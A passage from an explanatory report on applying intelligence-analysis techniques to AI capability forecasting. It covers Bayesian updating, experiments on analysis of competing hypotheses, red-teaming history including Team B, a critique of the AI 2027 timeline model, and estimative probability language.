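| Product | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Probability after the test | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the customer's failures if true | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.205 | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.017 |
| Probability after both | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The first four products add up to 0.41, so the outside test raises the probability of general capability from 40% to 68% (0.28 ÷ 0.41). The second four add up to about 0.427, so the customer's failures then lower it to 48% (0.205 ÷ 0.427). The analyst would get the same final probability by taking the evidence in the opposite order.

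General capability is twice as probable as hidden help, just as it was at the start. The test favoured general capability by 0.7 to 0.3 and the customer's failures favoured hidden help by the same ratio, so the two results cancel out and don't help the analyst choose between these two explanations.

The result is also sensitive to the inputs. The next table changes one at a time.

| Change | Final probability of general capability |
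|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| The prior for general capability is 0.20, and the others rise in proportion | 26% |
| Employees could easily have helped, so the test result has a probability of 0.6 under hidden help | 39% |
| Even capable models often need correcting, so the customer's failures have a probability of 0.5 under general capability | 61% |
| The analyst counts the outside test twice by mistake | 73% |

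An analyst could defend any of the first four rows, so the estimate should not rest on the difference between 48% and, say, 55%. The last row is the kind of error that circular reporting causes.

The calculation also assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation, meaning that if we knew which explanation was true, the result of the outside test would not change the probability of the customer's failures. This may be wrong, because the same badly designed software for running the model could have caused some of the evaluator's four failures and both of the customer's. The customer's report would then add less than the calculation assumes, and the probability would be between 48% and 68%.

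The explanations can also overlap. A developer might report selectively about a model that has improved only at familiar tasks. Bayes' rule requires exactly one explanation to be true, so the analyst has to define the explanations more narrowly, for example by asking which is the main reason for the claim. The four probabilities also add up to 100%, which leaves no room for an explanation nobody has thought of.

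### Experiments on whether ACH helps

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), a 2000 study by Robert Folker of the US Air Force found that ACH had a significant advantage over less formal approaches. Most later experiments found no such advantage.

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment in which Mandel and colleagues randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups. One group was trained in ACH for half a day and then used it, while the other worked however they liked and was trained afterwards. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% or 45%) and how common 12 traits were in each tribe. For example, the man was under 40, as were 90% of the people in two of the tribes but only 10% in the other two. If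 the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives correct probabilities of 46% for the most likely tribe and 31%, 15% and 8% for the others.

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examines the same analysts' written work, so the two papers provide evidence from only one experiment.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
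| Identified all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how diagnostic the evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Average error in the probabilities | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Average total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |

The average error is the average gap between the analysts' probabilities and the correct ones. Random answers would have had an average error of 0.33, so neither group did well. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it does not support the claim that ACH improves accuracy.

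ACH did help analysts recognise useful evidence. Their ratings of each trait's usefulness correlated at 0.68 with a mathematical measure, compared with 0.17 in the other group. But ACH users who rated the evidence well were hardly more accurate than those who rated it badly. The counting rule may be part of the reason, because it reduces each judgement to a few coarse scores. Of the 25 analysts using ACH, 20 ended with at least two tribes tied, as in the invented example, compared with three of the 16 analysts in the other group whose rankings the researchers could check. ACH also has no step for prior probabilities, which probably explains why so few of its users took account of the tribes' sizes.

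Most of the trained analysts did not follow ACH exactly. Only five based their choice solely on inconsistent evidence, as the method requires, and 19 combined the evidence for and against each tribe. The experiment therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after brief training. That is probably what an agency needs to know, though ACH might perform differently if analysts followed it strictly.

Simple arithmetic improved accuracy much more. When Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. When they then averaged the answers of all 50 analysts, it fell to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging the answers of three analysts gave much of the benefit. Some of this gain is automatic, because averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the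 tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers did not do.

Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested ACH on messier evidence, which a defender of the method could argue is more realistic. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check with a verbal probability, such as "likely", and reports from two informants with Admiralty Code grades. Participants first said what probability they attached to each phrase and grade, so the researchers could use Bayes' rule to calculate the answers that each person's own numbers implied. People who used ACH were no closer to those answers than people who did not. ACH users also treated evidence as favouring one side even when they considered it no better than a coin toss, giving it about a third of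 the weight of conclusive evidence.

Karvetski and Mandel describe an experiment they ran with a colleague, in which people using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence. Pointing out the overlap more clearly made this error worse. An ACH table has a separate row for each item and nowhere to record that two items share a source, so analysts have to check for circular reporting before they fill it in.

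Other researchers have reached similar results. Martha Whitesmith (2019) tested the version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) that the Cabinet Office teaches British analysts, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraqi weapons. ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, or on the influence of the order of the evidence. However, her study was small and had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), an experiment, participants favoured questions that might clear the suspect whether or not they used ACH. There was therefore no confirmation bias for ACH to correct, and participants did not apply the method properly.

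John Wilcox and David Mandel reviewed six experiments on ACH in their *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024). They concluded that ACH has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it may be useful, and they advised agencies not to make it compulsory. Mandel took part in several of the experiments, so the review is not fully independent. But Whitesmith and the legal researchers worked separately from him and also found no benefit.

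These experiments did not test whether ACH helps analysts think of explanations that others have missed, which was the main benefit Heuer claimed for it in the Indian case. The British analysts received the full list of tribes, and the Canadian participants knew there were only two possibilities. Mandel and colleagues see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should work on a harder one. This is a fair argument about weighing evidence, but it does not apply to listing hypotheses, because the easy problem left that step out.

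### Trading one bias for another

*Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (Chang, Berdini and colleagues, 2018) argues that a technique designed to correct one bias can produce the opposite bias. Heuer observed that analysts who use analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) commonly become less sure of what they thought they knew. He regarded this as a benefit, but it helps only analysts who were too confident to begin with, and analysts can also be underconfident.

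The Canadian participants were too cautious, whether or not they used ACH. After Karvetski and Mandel adjusted each person's two probabilities to add up to 100%, the probabilities were on average only 13 percentage points from 50%, while the participants' own readings of the evidence implied a distance of 33 points. AI experts have also tended to doubt rapid progress too much. A procedure that gives them more reasons to doubt a developer's claim could make their estimates less accurate, even if each reason is sensible.

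Chang and colleagues also criticise agencies for ignoring noise, meaning random differences between people's judgements of the same evidence. Every extra step in a procedure can add noise. Suppose three analysts agree that five pieces of evidence count weakly against hypothesis A and that three count more strongly against hypothesis B, but differ in how readily they use the "very inconsistent" rating, which gives a hypothesis two minus points instead of one. All three give A five minus points. The first analyst uses the rating for all three pieces of evidence against B, gives B six points and prefers A. The second never uses it, gives B three points and prefers B. The third uses it for two of the three pieces, gives B five points and has a tie.

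The experiments offer some support for this criticism. Karvetski and Mandel gave each participant pairs of mirror-image cases, so the probabilities should have mirrored each other too. They were off by an average of 22 percentage points among ACH users and 18 among the others, a difference that fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the British experiment, only one of the 25 ACH users applied the scoring rule consistently across the evidence, compared with four of the nine other analysts whose scoring the researchers could check.

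### The case for a written record

Defenders of structured techniques reply that the techniques have purposes besides accuracy. An analyst who completes an ACH table leaves a record of the evidence and how it affected the conclusion. Heuer points out that colleagues who disagree can use the table to find where they differ. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that key assumptions checks, ACH and similar techniques force analysts to explain their reasoning and consider alternatives. Heuer also doubted that the method needed experimental proof. In 2010 he wrote to other intelligence teachers that common sense was enough to show the value of starting with several hypotheses and looking for evidence inconsistent with them.

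RAND found that intelligence agencies were promoting structured techniques partly to make analysts' reasoning clearer to readers, but had done little to assess whether the techniques improved analysis.

A record is useful only if it shows how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the British experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users reached final conclusions that did not match their own revised tables. All 16 of the other analysts whose work the researchers could check reached conclusions that matched their notes. More than a third of the ACH tables would therefore have misled a reviewer. An analyst can also keep a record without ACH. The Bayes calculation for the invented example takes a few lines, and a critic who thinks 0.3 is too low for hidden help can change it and see the effect.

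### What AI evaluators can use

The experiments concerned tribes, graffiti and criminal suspects, so they are only indirect evidence about judging AI models. They suggest that evaluators should skip the ACH count and have several people estimate probabilities separately, adjust each person's estimates to total 100%, and then average them across people. This method had the best results with the British analysts. Both it and listing rival explanations take little effort. Nobody has shown that listing explanations improves accuracy, but evaluators will not look for hidden help if they never consider it.

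Unlike most intelligence analysts, AI evaluators can often create the evidence they need. For example, Epoch AI offered explanations for why its o3 score differed from OpenAI's, and someone with enough access to the model could test them by changing one condition at a time. Writing down the explanations first helps the evaluator choose a test whose result depends on which one is true.

The analyst in the invented example most needs evidence that separates general capability from hidden help. Suppose the developer lets the evaluator run the model on ten new projects, using the evaluator's own computers without an internet connection. The analyst could keep the earlier estimates of the model's chance of finishing at least six projects under the other explanations, but lower the estimate under hidden help from 0.3 to 0.05, because employees could no longer intervene. The probability of general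 capability would then rise from 48% to 84% if the model finished at least six, and fall to 24% if it didn't.

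## Red cells, devil's advocates and competing teams

Analysts can list rival explanations and still underrate the ones they dislike, so intelligence agencies sometimes ask other people to attack an estimate before an official relies on it. This is one kind of red teaming, a term from Cold War exercises in which a "red" team played the Soviet side. The term now covers at least four activities.

### Four meanings of red teaming

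| Activity | Who does it | What they receive | What they produce | How it often fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a system | Security testers, AI developers' staff, hired experts | Access to the system | A list of attacks that worked | Readers take a short list as proof of safety |
| Playing an adversary | Officers and regional specialists | The adversary's forces, aims and habits | The adversary's likely moves | Players act as they would themselves, or organisers overrule them |
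| Arguing against the accepted view | A devil's advocate or a standing red cell | The finished estimate and its evidence | A written case against it | Colleagues treat it as a formality |
| Giving two teams the same evidence | The usual analysts and a second team | The raw evidence and the same question | Two estimates | The choice of members decides the answer |

In AI, red teaming usually means attacking a system, for example by trying to get a model to explain how to make a weapon. This can reveal a dangerous capability, but it doesn't test anyone's judgement about the model. A developer could attack its own model for months without asking whether its overall estimate of the model's abilities is right.

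The best-known failure of red teaming came in Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American war game. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who commanded the enemy side, sank more than a dozen American warships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do next, and he gave up his command in protest.

Devil's advocates and competing teams both work on estimates but have different jobs, though the most famous exercise of this kind confused the two. A devil's advocate makes the best case against a conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is true. A competing team should reach its own conclusion, which may match the first team's.

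### Team A and Team B

In August 1975, a board of outside advisers to President Ford proposed a "competitive analysis" of Soviet forces because it thought National Intelligence Estimates had been too low. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), CIA director William Colby put off the proposal, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to an experiment in 1976. The agencies' own analysts were Team A. Two of the three B teams studied technical questions. The third, which studied Soviet objectives, is the one now usually called "Team B".

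Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) states that the team's members were chosen because they took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the team. They were asked to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more threatening than the estimates suggested, but not whether a case could be made that they were less threatening. They had 12 weeks, which they admitted was too short.

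Team B accused the agencies of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders shared American leaders' view of nuclear war as mutual suicide. It also thought that analysts relied too much on technical sensor data, neglected what Soviet leaders wrote, and missed the overall build-up because they considered each weapon separately. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might pose their greatest near-term threat between about 1980 and 1983.

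Team B's treatment of missing evidence was much weaker. It found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a system for detecting submarines by means other than sound. Team B found this hard to understand given how much research the Soviet Union had done, and suggested that some such systems might already be in use. If an analyst counts both finding a weapon and not finding it as signs that it exists, no search can prove the analyst wrong.

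Later evidence contradicted Team B on most points that could be checked. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. In 1989 the CIA reviewed its own estimates since the mid-1970s and found that they had overstated how fast Soviet strategic forces would modernise, even though Team B had thought the CIA's estimates too mild. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, concluded in *Watching the Bear* that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the 1976 estimate had been wrong.

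The evidence on Soviet aims is more mixed. After the Cold War, researchers working for the Pentagon interviewed former Soviet officials and officers and found that the Soviet military had prepared to fight a nuclear war, but that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness. Team B also had a point about method. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* called the charge that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet intentions "far too simplistic", but agreed that they put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified still affect American assessments. Analysts could have reasoned badly in the ways Team B described and still overestimated Soviet aggressiveness, because a flaw in reasoning does not show whether the resulting estimate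 is too high or too low.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the two technical teams had made useful contributions, with give and take on both sides. It concluded that the choice of members for the objectives team had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies had also sent fairly junior specialists to debate prominent outsiders, and someone had leaked one-sided accounts to the press. The committee recommended that outsiders continue to review estimates, but in panels with a wider range of opinion.

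Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a member of the committee, defended the selection. He wrote that the aim was to find out why earlier estimates had been misleading, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the missile gap. This is a good argument for a devil's advocate, which is the job Team B did. But its supporters treated the result as a competing estimate, which readers expect to come from people who were free to reach either answer.

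The subject each team assessed may also have mattered. Paul Warnke, a former arms control official quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, thought outside experts might usefully assess Soviet capabilities but not Soviet objectives. The committee's verdict on the three teams fits this view. For AI, this suggests that a second team would be more useful for assessing what a model can do, where a new test may settle the argument, than for assessing what its developer intends.

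### The CIA Red Cell

Within days of the September 11 attacks, CIA director George Tenet set up the Red Cell, a small group of analysts who would question what the rest of the agency believed. It writes short memos that offer an alternative view or explore an unlikely event. WikiLeaks published two of them in 2010. One was about what would happen if other countries came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, and the other was about how to keep Western European publics from turning against the war in Afghanistan.

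Neither memo was a rival estimate with a probability that could be scored later. Memos like these can make officials think about something they had ignored, but it is hard to tell whether the memos make estimates more accurate. An agency can also have a red cell and not use it where it matters. In 2004 the Senate intelligence committee found that the agencies had not used red teams or devil's advocates to challenge their assumptions about Iraqi weapons.

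### Israel's review unit

Israel created a permanent devil's advocate after Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in October 1973. In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, Bar (2025), a former Israeli intelligence officer, writes that Israeli intelligence had ample signs of the attack but interpreted them to fit a theory that ruled it out. Bar adds that American intelligence accepted Israel's view that the troop movements were an exercise and repeated it back to Israel, and this circular reporting made the Israelis more confident.

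The new unit in military intelligence became known by an Aramaic phrase that roughly means "the opposite is more likely". Its experienced officers write papers against the main assessments and can send them directly to the head of military intelligence and to senior decision makers. Bar describes the wider system as starting from hypotheses, including far-fetched ones, and working out what signs would appear if each were coming true. The agencies also competed to challenge one another. Bar thinks they did so partly to attract politicians' attention, but that the competition still improved their assessments.

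The unit's papers are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot count how often it was right. The unit did not stop Israeli intelligence from overestimating Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war, an error that a parliamentary inquiry criticised a year later. It also did not prevent Israel from being surprised when Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023. Bar writes that Israel had excellent intelligence on Hamas, but that this detailed knowledge contributed too little to the overall assessment.

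The *New York Times* reported that in July 2023 an analyst outside the unit, in Israel's signals intelligence service, warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched an attack plan Israel had obtained. A colonel dismissed the warning, and the military did not act on it, even though the analyst believed it and knew the evidence well.

### Experiments on dissent

In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth, of the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues published experiments testing whether dissent works better when it is sincere. In some small groups discussing a problem, one person really disagreed with the majority. In others, someone argued the same position because the researchers had asked them to play devil's advocate. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. Role-playing had less effect even when the others knew that the devil's advocate agreed with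 the assigned position. In a related study, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

These experiments measured how people thought, not whether they reached the right answer. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues used a task with a right answer, in which groups of three had to choose the best of several job candidates but each member received only part of the information. Groups that disagreed at the start chose the best candidate more often than groups that agreed, even if none of their members had initially preferred that candidate. The groups that disagreed discussed the evidence more thoroughly, so dissenters can be useful even when they are wrong.

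Assigned dissent still seems better than none. In Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments, people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received only the recommendation. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model play the devil's advocate for groups using advice from another AI system. The model's objections showed some promise in helping groups judge when to rely on that advice. This would be an easy way to get a first set of objections. None of these experiments involved real intelligence estimates, but they suggest that agencies should look for people who already disagree before they assign someone to argue the opposing case.

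### Outsiders test the AI 2027 model

Some of the most influential estimates of AI progress come from mathematical models that few people have checked. Sarma and colleagues note that researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the models' results or find errors in their code. They call for "red-teaming core assumptions" of such models, showing how the results change with different inputs, and comparing predictions with actual outcomes. They want several institutions to do this, independently of the AI companies.

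One outsider had already done much of this for a single model. In April 2025 the non-profit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Its supporting material included a computer model that forecast when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that would do an AI researcher's coding work much faster and more cheaply. In June titotal (2025), a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym, worked through the model's equations and code and criticised the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

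The main target was a curve for METR's time horizons, to which the forecasters gave a probability of about 40%. The first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for any number of doublings is therefore less than

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting value. One reader changed that value from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026. This is a serious fault, because a forecast based on current abilities should change a great deal if those abilities are almost nil.

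titotal also found that a graph the team had used to publicise the forecast did not come from the model. A key date that seemed to come from fitting a curve to benchmark scores was actually the forecasters' own judgement. The critique then showed six curves that arguably fit METR's data, depending on which points one ignores. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. According to the scenario's authors, hundreds of people had reviewed its text, but checking the model required someone to run the code. Even that was not always enough. *The practical value of flawed models* is by another reader who had experimented with the code and distrusted the same curve, but had missed many of the other problems.

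Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied publicly and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph was misleading and withdrew one of their arguments for the curve, but they still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility. They argued that some important factors had to be estimated without data, and that theirs was still the best model available.

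Lifland's median date for artificial general intelligence moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of the corrections to the model, and later to 2035, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. At first, events seemed to support a later date. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

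By November 2026 the forecasters had changed direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even their most aggressive August forecast had given so large an effect less than a 4% chance of occurring by then. They now expect AI that can replace a leading company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

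The critique was largely right about the model, but this does not mean the original forecast was too early. Lifland handled the uncertainty sensibly in 2025. The model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but he expected one in 2030 because he suspected the model contained mistakes he had not found. But unknown mistakes can make a forecast too late as well as too early. The August 2026 forecasts came from a newer and better-tested model, and they underestimated how much AI would speed up research.

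### What to ask a red cell about AI

A red cell on AI capability should therefore argue in both directions. Suppose the accepted view is that the best models can complete software tasks that take a person about a week. One group would argue that this estimate is too low, asking whether developers have stronger models in-house, how much more the models could do with better tools or more attempts, and whether the hardest available tasks are hard enough to reveal the models' limits. The other group would argue that it is too high, asking whether the test tasks resemble the training data, whether the human completion times are right, and whether models do as well on work that is hard to check.

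Both groups should see the same evidence, including any code, and have equally senior members. Ideally, members would already believe the position they argue. Each group should also say in advance what result would change its mind. Otherwise the first group can explain every failed test as a sign of hidden ability, as Team B did with submarine detection, and the second can dismiss every success as contamination.

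In the invented example, the analyst asks two colleagues to attack the 48% probability of general capability. One argues for 61%, because even capable models often need correcting, and the other for 39%, because employees could easily have helped. The analyst asks each what would settle the matter. The first wants a count of how often the model needs correcting on ordinary customers' projects, and the second wants the test run on the evaluator's own computers.

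## Stating probability and confidence

In March 1951, three years after Yugoslavia broke with Stalin, US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate that an attack on the country by its communist neighbours that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent what odds the agencies had in mind. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that his own answer was 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

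Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates what odds they had in mind when they agreed to the wording. Each gave a different answer, ranging from 20% to 80%. They had worked through the text together without noticing that they disagreed. It was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether the board had only seemed to agree on the earlier ones too. The attack never came, but this does not show whose odds were best, since an event with a 65% chance fails to happen about one time in three.

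### Kent's scale, the poets and the mathematicians

Kent and Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, decided to define the words used for probability. They first chose 11 phrases and assigned odds to each, but the evidence behind most estimates was too weak to support such fine distinctions, and readers could not have inferred them from the words anyway. They started again with five levels of probability and then chose a phrase for each.

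| Phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent reserved "possible" for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but for which analysts had too little evidence to give odds. Analysts were never to modify the word, so his rule would have banned "serious possibility". He also saw that readers might dismiss an event described as "improbable", even though a 30% chance of something important matters a great deal. An official who hears that a model "probably cannot" help someone build a weapon could make the same mistake, although a 30% chance that it can would justify precautions.

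Some of Kent's colleagues opposed the scale. He called them "poets", which he admitted was not a compliment, and his own side "mathematicians". The poets thought that a writer on uncertain matters could convey only a general sense, and that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. They liked phrases such as "may well", which Kent saw as a way to suggest odds without stating any. But he conceded that many readers are poets too and will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word.

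The mathematicians did not agree among themselves either. Photo-interpreters, for example, called a building a "possible" missile site when they thought that was its most likely use, which Kent would have called "probable". He gave up trying to get the agencies to adopt a single vocabulary, and his 1964 article was his first systematic attempt in almost 14 years to make the case for one.

### The American and British scales

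American analysts now have an official scale in ODNI's Directive 203, which gives two sets of terms for seven bands of probability. Analysts must use one set, and if they mix the two, they must tell readers that both express the same probabilities. British analysts use a different scale, the Probability Yardstick, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

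| American terms | American range | British term | British range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
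| Likely, or probable | 55–80% | Likely, or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

The British bands, unlike the American ones, have gaps between them, so a British analyst who thinks an event has a 22% chance has to choose the nearer band. The British scale also has no term for an even chance. Its fourth band, "realistic possibility", stops just short of 50%, and the name is the kind of modified "possibility" that Kent wanted to ban. An event with a 42% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst and a "realistic possibility" to a British one, which could cause trouble when the two countries write a joint assessment.

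The bands also exaggerate some differences and hide others. If an American analyst's probability rises from 54% to 56%, the term changes from "roughly even chance" to "likely". If it then rises to 79%, the term stays the same.

### Likelihood and confidence

Analysts report confidence separately from likelihood because two events can seem equally probable when the evidence about one is much better. An analyst might give a 50% chance of heads on a coin that has already been tossed a thousand times, and a 50% chance that one football team will beat another when the analyst knows nothing about either. Confidence is high in the coin estimate and low in the football estimate. One more toss would hardly change the first, but news that a team's best player was injured would change the second.

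ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high confidence" and "attack". The analyst should write that an attack is unlikely and explain in a separate sentence how good the evidence is.

The rule has not ended the confusion. An internal paper from 2019, which ODNI released in 2024, argues that it is time to consider refining or replacing confidence levels. Analysts had seldom used them before 2002, and that year's estimate on Iraqi weapons used them without explaining them. Directive 203 made them standard in 2007 without defining them. Agencies then disagreed about whether confidence should depend only on the sources or also on the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question and the chance of deception. Most products seemed to end up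 with "moderate" confidence.

The paper's more basic objection is that the same factors determine both likelihood and confidence. It illustrates this with two fictional countries, Sylvania and Freedonia. An analyst can sensibly judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow. But the paper calls it nonsensical to judge an invasion almost certain with low confidence, because weak evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

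Arithmetic supports this objection. An analyst's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities the analyst expects to hold after seeing new evidence. Otherwise, the analyst should change it now. If the analyst says 97%, there is at most a 6% chance that new evidence will lower it to 50% or less. Even if the probability rose to 100% in every other case, the average would be 0.06 × 50 + 0.94 × 100 = 97. A probability near 0% or 100% therefore implies that the analyst does not expect to change it much. In the middle of the scale, as with the coin and the match, a statement of confidence adds information that the probability doesn't contain.

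The paper sets out four options: better guidance, a more rigorous definition, a different measure, or leaving things as they are. British practice suggests how a more rigorous definition might work. British analysts rate confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would increase confidence. The UK government also notes that confidence can show how easily a judgement could change. An analyst who names the missing evidence and says how far it would move the probability tells the reader much more than one who only rates confidence as moderate.

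### The 1976 trial of percentages

The simplest way to avoid arguments about words is to use numbers, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) once did. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how Pentagon officials had complained for years about vague intelligence. Two DIA leaders at the time, Daniel Graham and Samuel Wilson, thought analysts could use numbers if weather forecasters could. Graham had worked under Kent, and the agency had already printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates.

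In January 1976 the DIA began putting percentages in the text of selected reports to show how probable each judgement was. It also added a letter, from A for high to C for low, for the analyst's confidence in the source material. It then asked 750 readers of one series of reports what they thought, and 128 replied. A majority favoured the percentages, which they said increased their confidence in the information, but respondents showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency began giving percentages for all major judgements in that series and dropped the letters.

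The survey is weak evidence that percentages helped. Only 17% of the readers replied, and readers with an opinion of the change may have been more likely to reply. The agency asked whether readers found the numbers useful, not whether they understood the judgements better or made better decisions.

The DIA continued the practice until at least August 1977 and probably for about two years more. Marchio has found no definitive explanation for its end, but thinks the departure of its main supporters was among the most important reasons. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence found little concern about the usual words for probability, and nobody mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow. Don Mathis, a DIA analyst at the time, blamed insufficient training in some cases and the agency's failure to track consistently how accurate its judgements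 were. Without such a record, analysts could not learn whether 60% would have been a better estimate than 70%.

### How readers interpret the words

Later experiments have measured the misunderstanding that Kent discovered by accident. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues showed people sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has its own scale of probability words, and asked what probability the authors meant. When readers saw only the words, 21% of their best guesses fell within the official range. A link to the scale did not help (19%), but printing the range in brackets after the word raised the figure to 30%.

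Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, ran a similar experiment with the scale from Directive 203. They showed 924 volunteers, mostly from Australia, eight statements from American intelligence reports, including one saying that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. Each person gave a lowest, best and highest guess at the intended probability. The researchers measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone gave 1–15% for "very unlikely", which officially means 5–20%, the two ranges shared 10 of the 19 points they covered together, an overlap of 53%.

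| What readers saw | Average overlap with the official range | Best guesses inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | 32% | 59% |
| The word, with a link to the full scale | 39% | 64% |
| The word, with the range shown when the cursor was over it | 40% | 65% |
| The word, followed by the range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only brackets made a large difference. About half of the people given a link never clicked it, and the rest clicked it for an average of two of the eight statements. An agency that defines its terms in a separate document should therefore assume that many readers will not look up the definitions.

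The result for brackets is less impressive than it seems, because these readers could see the answer. Even so, 18% of their best guesses were outside the range they had just seen. Some may have thought the writers meant something else, or let their own opinion of Afghanistan affect the answer. Readers' interpretations of "unlikely" differed most from the official scale. When people interpreted the word on its own, their average best guess was 22%, close to the bottom of the official 20–45% range. This supports Kent's worry that readers underestimate a 30% chance when an analyst calls it improbable.

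The problem extends beyond intelligence. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "very likely" to mean 84% on average, but with wide variation. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews suggest that each person uses a given word fairly consistently but that usage differs between people, although some studies have found that context changes even one person's interpretation. Individual consistency makes misunderstandings hard to notice, because the word seems clear to each reader.

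Whether the word or the number comes first may also matter. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments by Jenkins and colleagues in which people tended to link "unlikely" and "unlikely (20% chance)" with outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of what could happen, but did not do so with "20% chance (unlikely)". An analyst who uses both should probably put the number first.

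### What rounding costs, and the fear of false precision

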